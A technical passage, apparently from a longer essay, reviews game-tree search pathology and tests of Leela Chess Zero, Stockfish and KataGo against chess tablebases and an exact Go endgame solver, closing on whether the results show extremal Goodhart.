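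The last column drops the assumption of independence. Suppose the evaluator gives a false win because of an arrangement on the board that the next few moves leave in place. Then all of Black's good replies lead to false wins, however many there are. As long as the arrangement lasts, the searched score is wrong exactly when the original score was, which is 0.1% of the time. The rate can rise if White's moves can create such an arrangement. If each of White's 10 moves has its own 0.1% chance of creating a lasting one, the searched score is wrong about 1% of the time.

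Real evaluators presumably make both isolated and persistent errors. If one false win in ten persists and Black always has two good replies, two plies of search cut the error rate from 0.1% to about 0.011%, and more than nine-tenths of the errors that remain are persistent. A large error can therefore matter less than a smaller one that persists. An isolated overestimate of 0.99 almost never reaches the top of such a tree, while a persistent overestimate of 0.2 reaches it unchanged.

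### Game-tree pathology

The column with one good reply is a simple case of an effect that surprised computer scientists around 1980, in which passing values up the tree can make them less reliable. Chess programs had improved steadily as faster machines let them search deeper, and almost everyone assumed that deeper search led to better decisions. Don Beal then analysed minimax with a simple mathematical model and, according to the Chessprogramming Wiki, found that the values passed up the tree were somewhat less trustworthy than the evaluator's own scores. Dana Nau independently reached a similar result and called the effect pathology.

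*Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) studies games without draws in which every position has *m* + *n* moves. If the side to move can win, *m* of its moves keep the win and *n* lose it. The evaluator returns a whole number from 0 to *r*. Its errors are independent from position to position, and its scores for lost positions are distributed as a mirror image of its scores for won ones.

Nau proved that for almost every such evaluator, and for all but finitely many values of *m* and *n*, the chance that minimax picks a winning move tends to

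$$\frac{m}{m+n}$$

as the search gets deeper, provided that it doesn't reach the end of the game. A player who picked moves at random would do equally well. The reason is that with more depth, it becomes more and more likely that all the moves end up with the same score, which leaves the program to choose among them by chance.

The smallest tree of this type gives each player two moves, one of which is right. Suppose the evaluator can only return "win" or "loss" and is wrong about one position in 100. A program that looks one ply ahead finds the right move 99% of the time. Applying minimax to the error rates level by level gives 93% for a search of seven plies and 79% for eleven, and the figure keeps falling towards 50% as the search deepens. Each extra ply doubles the number of positions the program evaluates, and usually at least one of them has an error that one side can use.

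Nau's trees are artificial, but pathology also turned up in a game that Judea Pearl had invented to measure the efficiency of search methods. The players take turns cutting a board of random ones and zeros in half and throwing one half away, until a single square remains and decides the winner. *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) calculated how often minimax finds the right move using the natural evaluator, which counts the ones left on the board. Searching deeper tended to help with seven or fewer moves left, but with more moves left it increasingly often hurt, unless the search came within a move of the end. The evaluator becomes much more accurate as the game goes on, so such improvement is not enough to guarantee that searching deeper helps.

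### Why real games mostly escape

Nau observed from the start that chess and checkers don't seem to suffer from pathology, and suspected that other factors override it. *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) gives the most common explanation, that nearby positions depend on each other. A chess player who is a queen ahead, for example, will still be winning after most sensible moves, whereas the two halves of a board in Pearl's game are independent.

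Nau tested this idea in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (1983) with another family of games, in which every move carries a number and the sum of the numbers along the path decides the game. Two positions that share most of their history therefore usually have similar values. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) reports that this similarity between siblings was enough to remove pathology from minimax. The two-ply example suggests why. If most moves in a winning position keep the win, the opponent has many good replies to each bad move, so an isolated false win among those replies does no harm.

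Similarity between the evaluator's errors is distinct from similarity between the true values. If the evaluator misjudges 10 neighbouring positions together, White has one chance of finding a false win instead of 10, so the error rate doesn't grow with depth. But the evaluator also misjudges Black's good replies together, so the error rate doesn't shrink either. Related errors can prevent pathology but leave mistakes that search can't repair.

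Games that can end suddenly have some extra protection against evaluation errors, because a checkmate has an exact score. In the two-ply example with only one good reply per move, if nine of those replies give checkmate, only one White move can still be mistaken for a win, and the searched score is wrong 0.1% of the time instead of 1%. Go has few endings of this kind, so the effect should matter more in chess.

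How finely an evaluator scores positions also affects how errors spread. Luštrek (2008), in *Pathology in heuristic search*, used a minimax model with real-valued scores and found that modelling the evaluator's error appropriately was enough to eliminate the pathology. When an evaluator can only return "win" or "loss", every error is as large as it can be, and many moves tie. On a fine scale most errors are small, and a move that is clearly better usually stays ahead.

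Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, compared these explanations on synthetic trees, two chess endgames and kalah, a game of moving seeds between pits. By Nguyen and Ramanujan's account, they found pathology strongest where positions have many moves, neighbouring positions have unrelated values and the evaluator returns few distinct scores. Pathology wasn't widespread in real games, but it occurred in parts of chess and some variants of kalah. Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, argue that any game either player can win should contain some sections where shallower search is better. They modified minimax to recognise such sections and stop searching there.

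### When more search hurts Monte Carlo tree search

All of this work on pathology in two-player games concerned minimax. Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether MCTS can also get worse with more search. They used UCT, an early and still common form of MCTS. UCT has no policy network to suggest moves, but as in AlphaZero's search, an exploration constant sets the size of the bonus for moves with few visits.

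Their artificial trees resemble Nau's but have adjustable difficulty. Every position is a win for one side. If the side to move can win, one of its moves, chosen at random, keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with probability γ, the critical rate. If the side to move can win and has 10 moves, on average 10 of them keep the win at γ = 0, 5.5 at γ = 0.5, 1.9 at γ = 0.9 and 1 at γ = 1.

In the two-ply calculation, averaged over these cases, minimax multiplies a small false-win rate by about 10γ⁹. The factor is 10 at γ = 1, 3.9 at γ = 0.9 and 0.02 at γ = 0.5, and passes 1 at about γ = 0.77. When Nguyen and Ramanujan ran minimax with alpha-beta pruning on their trees, they found pathology mainly at critical rates of 0.7 and above. The agreement is rough because the calculation assumes rare false wins, while their evaluator gave graded scores that often failed to separate won from lost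 positions.

They varied the critical rate, the number of moves per position, the exploration constant and the source of the evaluator's scores. For each combination, they generated 500 trees of depth 50, ran UCT for 10 to 100,000 iterations, and recorded how often it found a correct first move. To get realistic errors, they took about 100,000 chess positions with each of two sampling methods, classed each position as won or lost with a 20-ply Stockfish 13 search, and recorded Stockfish's score without any search. Each position in an artificial tree then received a score drawn at random from the chess positions of the same class.

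At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse choices at every setting of the other parameters. UCT could choose well with 100 iterations and worse with 10,000. At a rate of 0.9, the effect depended on the other settings and was clearest with many moves per position and a large exploration constant. At 0.5, it was almost absent. Trees of depth 200 and 2,000 gave the same result at a critical rate of 1, and scores based on Othello mostly did too. UCT showed few signs of this pathology in Pearl's game, but the trees there had to be much smaller.

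Evaluation errors are not the only cause. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that at a critical rate of 1, UCT gets worse with more search even if the evaluator is perfect, provided that the exploration constant is large enough to make it visit all moves evenly. Take a position with 10 moves, one of which wins, and compare the winning move with a losing one:

| Plies after the move | Share of positions won for the player, after the winning move | After a losing move |
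|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100% | 90% |
| 2 | 10% | 9% |
| 3 | 91% | 90.9% |

The gap between the averages for won and lost starting positions shrinks to a tenth of its size with each ply, because 9 out of every 10 moves in a winning position are blunders. The average over all positions at a given depth soon reflects little more than whose turn it is. Minimax with perfect scores would avoid this problem because it ignores moves that neither side would play.

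The proof requires an exploration constant of about 233,000 for a search of 10,000 iterations, while the textbook formula uses about 1.4. In the experiments, pathology often appeared at values far below the proof's, but with perfect scores it appeared only when UCT explored heavily.

How much of this applies to chess is unclear. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated the critical rate of real chess positions by comparing a position's deep-search score with the scores after each legal move, and found rates above 0.9 in 40–50% of the positions they sampled. But they counted any change in the sign of the score as a change of result, so a move that turns a tiny advantage into a tiny disadvantage counts as a losing blunder even though both positions may be draws. Their trees also give every position an independent score, so the evaluator's errors at successive positions never share a cause. On the other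 hand, modern engines use a policy network that steers most visits to sensible moves. The study shows that MCTS can be pathological, but not that strong chess or Go programs are affected. Its recommendation to plot decision quality against search effort before relying on more search applies to any engine.

### Averaging or taking the maximum

If a search concentrates on good moves, averaging has an advantage over minimax when the evaluator makes isolated errors. Suppose a branch is bad for White and deserves a score of 0.10, but the evaluator mistakes the first position MCTS visits there for a win and scores it 0.99. The high score attracts more visits. If the positions that follow get accurate scores of 0.10, the branch's average falls to 0.19 after 10 visits and 0.11 after 100. If the evaluator makes the same error on those positions, the average stays at 0.99 and the branch takes more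 and more visits from the other moves.

The same holds for small errors. Let each score have an error with standard deviation σ, and let any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error over *n* scores is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

If each score's error has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the errors are uncorrelated, the average of 10,000 scores has a standard error of 0.0005. With a correlation of 0.1 between the errors, the standard error never falls below about 0.016, however many positions the search visits, because averaging does not reduce the part of the error that the positions share.

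Silver and colleagues combined AlphaZero's neural network with MCTS instead of minimax partly because, they argued, errors cancel in large averages. The argument has limits, because Stockfish has used a neural-network evaluator with minimax since 2020 and has become stronger.

Averaging also does harm when the outlying score is correct. If a move has averaged 0.8 over 1,000 visits and the search then discovers a forced loss, the move still averages 0.4 after another 1,000 visits that all return 0. Minimax would drop the score to 0 at once. Ramanujan and colleagues found that UCT tends to misjudge chess positions like this, where the opponent has a short forced win.

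In *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration*, Painter, Baioumy and colleagues (2024) compared passing maximums and averages up the tree in Go, using KataGo's networks. They tested five search algorithms, two of their own and three from earlier work, that pick moves at random with higher probabilities for better scores. One version of each algorithm passed up the tree either the best score or a softened maximum that also rewards keeping many options open, and the other passed up averages. The average did better in all five cases. Painter and colleagues explain that the maximum versions were sensitive to noise in the network's evaluations and passed it on.

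The margins vary widely, however. Against the two algorithms that used a pure maximum, averaging won by 31 games to 19 and by 26 to 24. Two equally strong players would produce a gap at least as wide as the combined 57 to 43 in roughly one 100-game match out of five. The large victories, 50–0, 47–3 and 40–10, came against the softened maximum, whose reward for keeping options open can favour the wrong move even when every score is accurate. The programs also had a fixed time per move instead of a fixed number of visits, and maximum backups take longer to compute. The results fit the idea that a maximum passes on noise, but they are weak evidence for it because the experiment didn't measure the noise separately.

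In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined the value errors of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that isn't given the rules for use in its search. MuZero learns to predict an internal representation of the position after each move and searches through these predictions, which get less accurate the further ahead it looks. The researchers trained it on 9×9 Go, the five-in-a-row game Gomoku and three Atari video games. They then compared the network's values for the predicted positions with its values for the real ones, both for single positions and for averages over 15 or 30 consecutive positions.

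In Go, averaging made the error much smaller. Guei and colleagues say the likely reason is that the values of predicted positions are sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Gomoku showed a similar trend. In the Atari game Pong, averaging had no significant effect, which suggests that the errors there consistently go in the same direction. These results show the contrast between isolated and persistent errors, but along single lines of play rather than across a whole search tree.

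More search also helped in the two board games and made no difference in Pong, where MuZero already achieved the best possible score. In the Atari games Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once MuZero used thousands of simulations per move. Guei and colleagues suggest that accumulated prediction errors may be the cause.

This error measure misses an important kind of mistake because it compares two outputs of the same network, neither of which is the true result. If the network wrongly evaluates both the real position and the predicted one as wins, the measured error is zero.

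## Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish against solved chess endgames

Finding out whether a real evaluator's errors persist or disappear a move or two later requires a real engine, not an artificial tree, and positions whose result under perfect play is known. Chess has hundreds of trillions of such positions, all with few pieces on the board.

### Endgame tablebases

A tablebase stores the result under perfect play of every legal position with a given set of pieces. Programs build it by retrograde analysis, starting from all the checkmates, which are lost for the side to move. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. The program applies these two rules until it can label no more positions, and the remaining positions are draws. Captures and promotions lead to other sets of pieces, so the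 program needs the tables for those sets first.

Building an endgame tablebase amounts to running minimax to the end of the game. It uses no evaluator, so the stored result is the true value unless there is a bug.

The tables are complete for up to seven pieces, counting the kings. *Op1*, an announcement from the free chess website Lichess, gives about 420 trillion distinct legal positions with seven pieces and almost 100 times as many with eight. Lichess now offers a 63-tebibyte table for the 1.3% of eight-piece positions in which a white and a black pawn face each other on the same file. This group includes about half of the eight-piece endings in practical games.

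Tablebases also record how far away the win is. Depth to mate counts the plies to checkmate if the winner takes the shortest route and the loser holds out as long as possible. *Tablebase revelations* (2026) links to an eight-piece position with a win in 584 moves, although in a real game the defender could claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move.

### Wrong moves with three and four pieces

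Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero version 0.27 against tablebases. They used two networks from the T60 training run. The weak one had received 60 updates from a random start and had a self-play rating of 1,717. The strong one, the best of the run up to May 2021, was rated 3,062. Each network chose a move twice in every test position, first by taking its policy's top move without search and then by using MCTS.

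A move counted as a mistake if it changed the result under perfect play, from a win to a draw or loss or from a draw to a loss. A slow win counted as correct. The study left out positions where every move leads to the same result, including all lost positions, because no mistake is possible there. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, 2021), the master's thesis behind the paper, explains the choice of endings. In the four-piece endings, each side had a king and one other piece, and both sides had to have some winning positions. King and queen against king and bishop, for example, is missing because only the side with the queen can win.

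In the three-piece endings, the strong network made five mistakes in 54,031 positions without search and none with 400 simulations. The table gives the number of mistakes in the four-piece endings, and its last two columns come from Haque's thesis. Capital letters are White's pieces and small letters are Black's, so KQkr is king and queen against king and rook. P is a pawn.

| Ending | Positions | Weak, no search | Weak, 400 | Strong, no search | Strong, 400 | Strong, 800 | Strong, 1,600 |
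|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| KQkq | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 12,740 | 3,075 | 36 | 24 | 6 |
| KQkr | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 | 18 | 1 |
| KRkr | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KPkp | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 | 129 | 52 |
| KPkq | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 46,981 | 6,132 | 13 | 5 | 4 |
| KPkr | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 60,605 | 13,227 | 196 | 73 | 26 |
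| All six | 20,633,233 | 2,061,880 | 171,936 | 47,581 | 714 | 249 | 89 |

With the strong network, 400 simulations removed 98.5% of the mistakes, and each doubling after that removed almost two-thirds of those that remained. Mistakes did not increase in any endgame at any step. These searches are small and would take at most a fiftieth of a second at AlphaZero's speed.

Search helped the weak network less. With 400 simulations, its mistakes fell 12-fold, compared with 67-fold for the strong network. With 1,600 simulations, it still made 79,991 mistakes, more than the strong network made without search. This fits the two-ply calculation for lost positions, in which search removes a larger share of false wins when the evaluator produces fewer of them. But the weak network's policy also steers the search towards worse moves, and the counts can't separate the two causes.

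Haque and colleagues also report separate error rates for won and drawn positions, but several contradict their counts of mistakes. In KPkq, both rates without search are about 100 times too low, as if they were fractions labelled as percentages. In KPkr, the rate for won positions with 400 simulations would imply thousands of mistakes, but the count is 196. The paper's observation that Leela usually plays drawn positions more accurately than won ones is uncertain because it rests on these rates.

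### Long wins and rare positions

Haque and colleagues sorted positions by decision depth to see where the mistakes occur. The decision depth of a won position is its depth to mate. For a drawn position, it is the longest depth to mate after any losing move, which is how far ahead a player might have to look to see why that move loses.

Without search, the strong network made mistakes at all depths, including very shallow ones. Its error rate was highest at depths that contain few positions. Haque and colleagues suspect that the network saw too few such positions in training. That is plausible, but they counted positions in the tablebase, and self-play may reach some kinds of positions far more often than others. They list counting positions in the actual training data as future work. Error rates also vary more by chance at depths with few positions.

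In KQkr, a search of 400 simulations removed every mistake at shallow depths, however rare the positions, and the remaining mistakes were all in positions with long wins or distant losses. A later talk by Haque, Husna and colleagues, *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, puts the limit of this error-free range at a decision depth of 35 plies. The limit doesn't hold in every endgame, as Haque's thesis shows some mistakes at shallow depths in KPkq and KQkq even after search. Beyond the limit, the error rate doesn't rise steadily with depth.

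### Four positions in detail

Haque and colleagues followed the search step by step in four positions. The values in these examples are on AlphaZero's scale from −1 to 1, so an error looks twice as large as it would on a scale from 0 to 1.

In the first position, from KQkq, the queen move Qg1 wins and Qa1 only draws. The policy gave Qa1 a slightly higher probability, 0.107 against 0.097. But the evaluator scored the position after Qg1 at 0.35 and the one after Qa1 at 0.01, and the search switched to Qg1 after a few simulations, even though the evaluator had underrated the win by 0.65.

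In the second example, from KPkr, White wins with Kd3 or Kd5 and draws with Kc3. The evaluator scored the position after Kc3 at 0.91, a false win, and the won positions after Kd3 and Kd5 at 0.85 and 0.39. The policy also favored Kc3, and the engine still chose it after 1,600 simulations. When the search continued, Kc3 kept the highest average score for 6,000 simulations, and the engine didn't change its move until about 12,000. The evaluator therefore also overrated many of the positions that follow Kc3, since accurate scores there would have lowered the average much sooner.

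The third position is another KQkq ending. Kb5 wins and Kd6 draws, and the policy gave Kb5 a slightly higher probability. The evaluator scored the two resulting positions at 0.27 and 0.28, so it barely distinguished a win from a draw. The engine played Kd6 with 400 simulations and Kb5 with 800, because the evaluator was more accurate on the later positions than on the first ones.

In the fourth, search overrode a correct policy for longer. White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. Pushing the pawn to d4 wins, and Kb3 draws. The policy preferred d4, but the evaluator scored the position after it at 0.11 and the one after Kb3 at 0.15. The search chose Kb3 at 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations. In the winning line, which Haque traces in the thesis, both pawns become queens, and White's queen then wins Black's with a series of checks. The values along this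 line stay close to 0 until the last of those checks, 15 plies from the start, where they jump above 0.99. The average score for d4 rose sharply at about 2,200 simulations, and the engine played it from about 2,700.

In three of these four positions, the evaluator underrated a win, by 0.65, 0.73 and 0.89. Only the KPkr position had a large overestimate, the kind of error that matters most for selection because it attracts the search. The researchers picked these positions because they were interesting, so the four cases don't show how often each kind of error occurs.

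### When search made the move worse

Haque's thesis lists all 19 four-piece positions, out of 20.6 million, in which the policy was right and the searches with 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations were all wrong. They make up about a fifth of the 89 mistakes left at 1,600 simulations.

The errors on the list come in clusters. Seventeen of the positions are KPkp endings, and seven of those are copies of others on the list with the colors swapped, some also mirrored from left to right. Of the other ten, eight belong to three groups whose members differ only in the squares of the kings or in a pawn's position by one step. The fourth position above belongs to one of these groups, as does the same position with Black's pawn on g6. The other two positions on the list are KPkr endings with White's pawn on c7 and Black's king on a5, as in the position that took 12,000 simulations. The evaluator probably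 gets neighboring positions wrong together, so these look like persistent errors.

The thesis also covers the five-piece ending of king, queen and rook against king and queen (KQRkq). Haque drew a random 1% sample, and 830,716 positions in it met the test's conditions. The table shows the strong network's mistakes per million positions.

| Simulations | Six four-piece endings | KQRkq |
|---:|---:|---:|
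| 0 | 2,306 | 18,573 |
| 400 | 35 | 857 |
| 800 | 12 | 516 |
| 1,600 | 4 | 278 |

Without search, the error rate is eight times as high with five pieces as with four, and with 1,600 simulations it is more than 60 times as high. The extra piece therefore made errors more common and harder for search to remove. Haque chose this ending partly for its difficulty, so the engine may do better in other five-piece endings. Draws were harder than wins here, and with 1,600 simulations the engine still spoiled 0.105% of drawn positions and 0.011% of won ones.

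Positions where search spoiled a correct policy choice at all three budgets were also more common, with 27 in the sample, or about 1 in 31,000 positions, compared with about 1 in a million for four pieces. Haque examined one in which two moves win and three draw. The search chose a winning rook move for its first 36 simulations, then preferred drawing moves until simulation 80,187, when it settled on the other winning move. Haque calls this local pathology. It is a real example of the effect that Nguyen and Ramanujan produced with artificial trees, although here it ended after roughly one second of search at AlphaZero's speed.

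But a long win is not necessarily difficult. In the KQRkq position with the longest win, 131 plies from mate, the policy and the evaluator both ranked a winning move first, and the search never switched to a different move.

### Stockfish on the same kind of test

In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (2023), Sadmine, Husna and Müller ran a similar test with Stockfish 15.1 and Leela 0.29.0. They used four three-piece and seven four-piece endings, plus 1% samples of six five-piece endings in which Black has a king and a pawn. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, while Leela made mistakes in 1.32% and 1.07%.

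The totals combine endings with very different results. In won positions with a rook against a rook, Stockfish made 12,759 mistakes in 784,918 positions and Leela made 1,839. With a queen and a rook against a pawn, Stockfish made 2,388 mistakes in 931,942 positions and Leela made 10,634. Both did badly in drawn positions with a queen against a rook, where Stockfish made mistakes in 9.6% of them and Leela in 4.6%.

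The comparison has two weaknesses. First, Stockfish has no policy network, so its move "without search" presumably comes from scoring the position after each legal move. Second, Sadmine and colleagues set both engines to a rating of 2,850 to make them comparable. If they used Stockfish's own strength setting, some of its mistakes may be deliberate, since Haque notes that Stockfish sometimes selects weaker moves on purpose at lower skill levels.

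Leela's results also depend heavily on the network. In KRkr without search, the 2023 test found 9,150 mistakes in about 2.7 million positions, compared with 252 in 2.4 million for Haque's strong network. The later engine version evidently ran a weaker network, so the two studies can't show whether Leela's endgame play improved between them.

Sadmine and colleagues then gave both engines 400 nodes, a very small search for Stockfish, in the four sets of positions where their results had differed most. Both engines made far fewer mistakes, and Leela still made fewer than Stockfish.

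Some of Stockfish's mistakes have a recognizable cause. In the ending with queen and rook against a pawn, White was attacking the pawn in 87% of the won positions that Stockfish misplayed, but in only 57.5% of the positions it played correctly. Stockfish was therefore about five times as likely to make a mistake when the pawn was under attack as when it was not. Leela showed no such tendency in this ending. An error tied to a feature like this may persist for several moves.

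### Newer engines

The 2023 paper appears to be the latest direct test of these engines against tablebases. Later evidence comes from matches between two copies of Stockfish, only one of which can look up tablebase results during its search. If Stockfish often misjudged endings, the copy with the tables would win more games.

The advantage Stockfish gains from endgame tables has shrunk. *Stockfish github has nice syzygy test* (Jouni, 2020) reports that six-piece tables were worth about 20 Elo points in fast games and 10 in slower ones for a development version of Stockfish 10. The Chessprogramming Wiki gives only 2.7 points for Stockfish 15, which evaluates positions with a neural network. *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test* (Uski, 2025) quotes a result from the Stockfish wiki in which Stockfish 17.1 gained 1.26 points over 50,000 fast games, with a margin of error of 1.46. Even the full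 seven-piece tables added only about 1.8 points in the slower games that Uski reports in *7 piece tablebase gain for Stockfish*.

These matches suggest that Stockfish at full speed rarely turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, in a small ending. They are less informative about rare large errors. A gain of 1.26 Elo means that the copy without tables scored 49.82% instead of 50%, and a mistake made once in 10,000 games wouldn't noticeably change that score.

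### Wrong moves and wrong values

None of these studies measured the evaluator's errors directly. An engine can misjudge a position badly and still play the right move, as in the first KQkq example, and it can lose a win because two scores differ by 0.04. The number of wrong moves therefore doesn't show whether the errors are light-tailed or how many false wins there are. Haque and colleagues leave the accuracy of the value output to future work. Measuring it would take little extra computation, because Leela's network returns its value and policy together, and the tablebase supplies the true value to subtract.

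Sadmine and colleagues come closest to measuring the size of the errors. For four-piece positions that only one engine played correctly, they calculated how much the wrong move lost, in hundredths of a pawn. Ignoring the sign, the average was 408 where Leela was wrong and 282 where Stockfish was wrong, with standard deviations of 1,739 and 1,476. A few very large errors among many small ones would produce standard deviations several times the average. But engines usually show a forced mate as a huge number of pawns, which could have the same effect, and the paper doesn't give the full distribution.

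Small endings also favor search more than middlegames do, because even a short search can reach checkmate, or a capture that leaves an ending the network scores almost perfectly. In the pawn race, the evaluator was wrong for 14 plies, until the win of the queen made the result clear. Leela's training may have helped too. Leela Chess Zero's *TB Rescoring* (2018) describes a trial in which the project replaced the results of self-play games with tablebase results once five or fewer pieces were left. If the T60 networks received the same treatment, they learned from perfect results in the endings that Haque tested, an advantage they would not have in middlegames.

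In a game with more pieces, played between the two engines in the 23rd Computer Chess Championship, Leela was losing but built a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side cannot break through. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) reports that Stockfish scored one position from this game at +7 after searching 11 billion nodes, and that its score stayed above +3, which corresponds to a winning chance of over 99%, for more than 100 moves. The game ended in a draw. A newer Leela-style network gave the same position a 76% chance of a draw without any search. The game's result doesn't prove that the position was a draw under perfect play, and no tablebase has confirmed it. If it was a draw, Stockfish's score was a false win that searching 11 billion nodes did not correct.

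## KataGo against an exact solver for Go endgames

Go has no tablebases because the board fills up during play and there are too many possible endings to store. But a program can compute perfect play in one kind of Go endgame, where the stones already divide the board into small areas that don't affect one another.

*Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tests KataGo against an exact solver on Go endgames, much as earlier studies tested Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish. A position's true value is again its result under perfect play. With KataGo's strong network, more search first improved the choice of moves and then made it worse. The curve resembles the one for best-of-*n* with false wins, but the cause may be different.

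### How the solver finds the winning moves

The solver first marks the stones that can never be captured and the territory they enclose. The remaining points form connected regions, and the solver searches each region separately. These searches include sequences in which one player moves twice in a row, because the opponent may have played elsewhere in between.

The result for each fight is an expression rather than a single number. Müller, who developed the method, gives the example 0 | −2 || −3, counting points in Black's favor. If White moves there first, the fight ends at −3. If Black moves first, a second Black move makes it 0 and a White reply makes it −2. The solver uses these expressions to calculate how much each move gains, called its incentive. A move is optimal if its incentive is at least as large as every other move's. When the largest incentives can't be ranked against each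 other, the solver runs a minimax search over the leading candidates.

Splitting the board into separate fights greatly reduces the work of searching. *Decomposition Search* (Müller, 2000) reports that, for six fights covering 20 points, ordinary alpha-beta search needed about 464 million nodes and Müller's method needed 48 nodes. The method solved C.11, a puzzle with 29 fights and a 62-move solution, in 1.1 seconds.

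C.11 is one of 22 puzzles in *Mathematical Go*, a 1994 book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. White moves first in all of them and wins by half a point with perfect play. Husna (2024), in *Analyzing KataGo*, the master's thesis behind the paper, recounts that Berlekamp beat a Japanese champion from a plausible endgame position, then swapped colors and won again. Müller notes, however, that the fights in the puzzles are fully independent and the territories completely safe, while a real Go endgame is mixed with unsettled parts of the middlegame.

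### Success with little or no search

Husna and Müller built four test sets. The 22 original puzzles come from the book. The 22 modified puzzles contain the same fights, separated by walls that a program can prove safe. The perfect games set has 126 positions from games in which the solver played both sides, starting from nine of the modified puzzles. The C.11 subsets are 371 positions from simplified versions of C.11 in which some of the fights are already settled.

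The strong network has 18 blocks of layers and a self-play rating of 13,489, while the weak one has 6 blocks and a rating of 7,098. These ratings are on KataGo's own scale and can't be compared with chess ratings. A move counted as correct if it was on the solver's list of optimal moves. Because KataGo doesn't always choose the same move, Husna and Müller ran every setting five times and averaged the results.

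| Test set | Positions | Weak, no search | Weak, 100 visits | Strong, no search | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 22 | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified | 22 | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Perfect games | 126 | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| C.11 subsets | 371 | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Most original and modified puzzles have only one or two winning moves, while positions in the larger sets often have 4 to 10. With the strong network, searching with 100 visits removed about 70% of the mistakes in the perfect games but only 37% of those in the original puzzles.

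The larger sets also include positions with Black to move, which Black loses whatever it plays. A wrong move there loses points but doesn't change who wins. One of these is the only C.11 position that the strong network missed with 100 visits. Neither network solved it with any amount of search.

KataGo is also much better at keeping a win than at finding the most valuable move. In 345 of the C.11 positions, one move's incentive was at least as large as every other move's. With 100 visits, the strong network always played a move that was optimal for the final result, but it played one with the largest incentive only 73.8% of the time. Husna and Müller infer that KataGo looks for any win and hasn't learned small differences in the strength of moves. This does no harm in most games, but those differences decide the result in a puzzle with one winning move and a half-point margin.

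Husna and Müller also had KataGo play White against the solver. It won 109 of 120 games (90.8%) from positions in the perfect games, and all 333 from the C.11 subsets. KataGo's search in these matches was 100 visits according to the thesis and 500 according to the paper. KataGo did worse here than on single moves partly because it had to find several correct moves in a row. The 120 starting positions also come from only nine games, so one position that KataGo misplays could account for several of the 11 losses. Husna suspects that the network misjudges long corridors, which are narrow passages leading into a territory. KataGo often captures something of slightly lower value instead.

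### From 100 visits to 102,400

Husna and Müller then doubled the number of visits ten times, from 100 to 102,400. The weak network's success rate rose steadily on the original puzzles, the modified puzzles and the perfect games, but it reached only about 60% on the two hard sets, below the strong network's rate with 100 visits.

With the strong network, success on the same three sets first rose and then fell as the number of simulations increased. In the chess endgames, mistakes fell with every increase, but those searches stopped at 1,600 simulations.

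The researchers' accounts of this result differ. The thesis concludes that in certain endgames a shallower search works better than a deeper one. The paper suggests that in several endgames KataGo finds a correct move more by chance, even with this much search. A talk by Haque and colleagues on the same experiment describes the gains from more search as small and inconsistent. If the thesis is right, deeper search does harm in some endgames, but if the paper is right, the curve may fall by chance.

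### Puzzles C.3 and C.11

Husna ran some of the failures for more than 200,000 visits and tracked how the search rated each move. In the original puzzle C.3, only K1 wins. The policy gave K1 about 10% and three losing moves 35%, 17% and 11%. One of these, J13, looked promising at first but ended up with the lowest rating. K1's rating rose for a while and then fell back. F11, another losing move, started with a low policy probability but gradually overtook the others, and after 25,600 visits almost all further visits went to it.

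KataGo overrated the losing move it chose, F11, but did not score it as a win. Its estimate of White's winning chances stayed below 0.4 for every move, and the talk puts it at 0.30 to 0.34. The true value is 1 after K1 and 0 after F11, so KataGo underrated K1 by about 0.7 and overrated F11 by about 0.3. The larger error made the winning move look bad, so KataGo picked what it rated as the least bad option in a game it was losing by its own scores.

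The score of 0.3 may be a fair forecast of KataGo's own results if it would usually misplay the rest of the endgame as White.

The modified C.11 has four winning moves, G13, L4, P9 and Q17. The policy gave them about the same probabilities as the losing moves D11, F16 and C5. The search favored losing moves at first, then switched to the winning move P9 after about 1,600 visits. With more visits, the rating of P9 dropped and the search settled on the losing move C5.

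In this position, the losing moves scored high however long KataGo searched, but the winning moves scored about as high, and Husna and Müller conclude that KataGo can't distinguish the two groups here. Of two losing moves, D11 had a better estimated winning chance than C5, but C5 had the highest utility, which is what KataGo maximises. Utility also rewards a larger expected margin of points, and that bonus can decide the move when the winning chances are nearly equal.

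### Whether this is extremal Goodhart

The curve supports extremal Goodhart because a stronger search for high scores led to worse moves. The positions are also unusual. Self-play games rarely come down to 29 separate fights and half a point, so the network was probably trained on few positions like C.11, and what it learned from ordinary endgames may not carry over. The error on C5 also persisted.

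But in extremal Goodhart the optimisation itself leads to unusual states with very high scores. Here the researchers chose positions that were already unusual before the search began. In C.3, no move had a high score at any point. In C.11, a high score was correct for the starting position, and C5 stood out only slightly from moves that really win.

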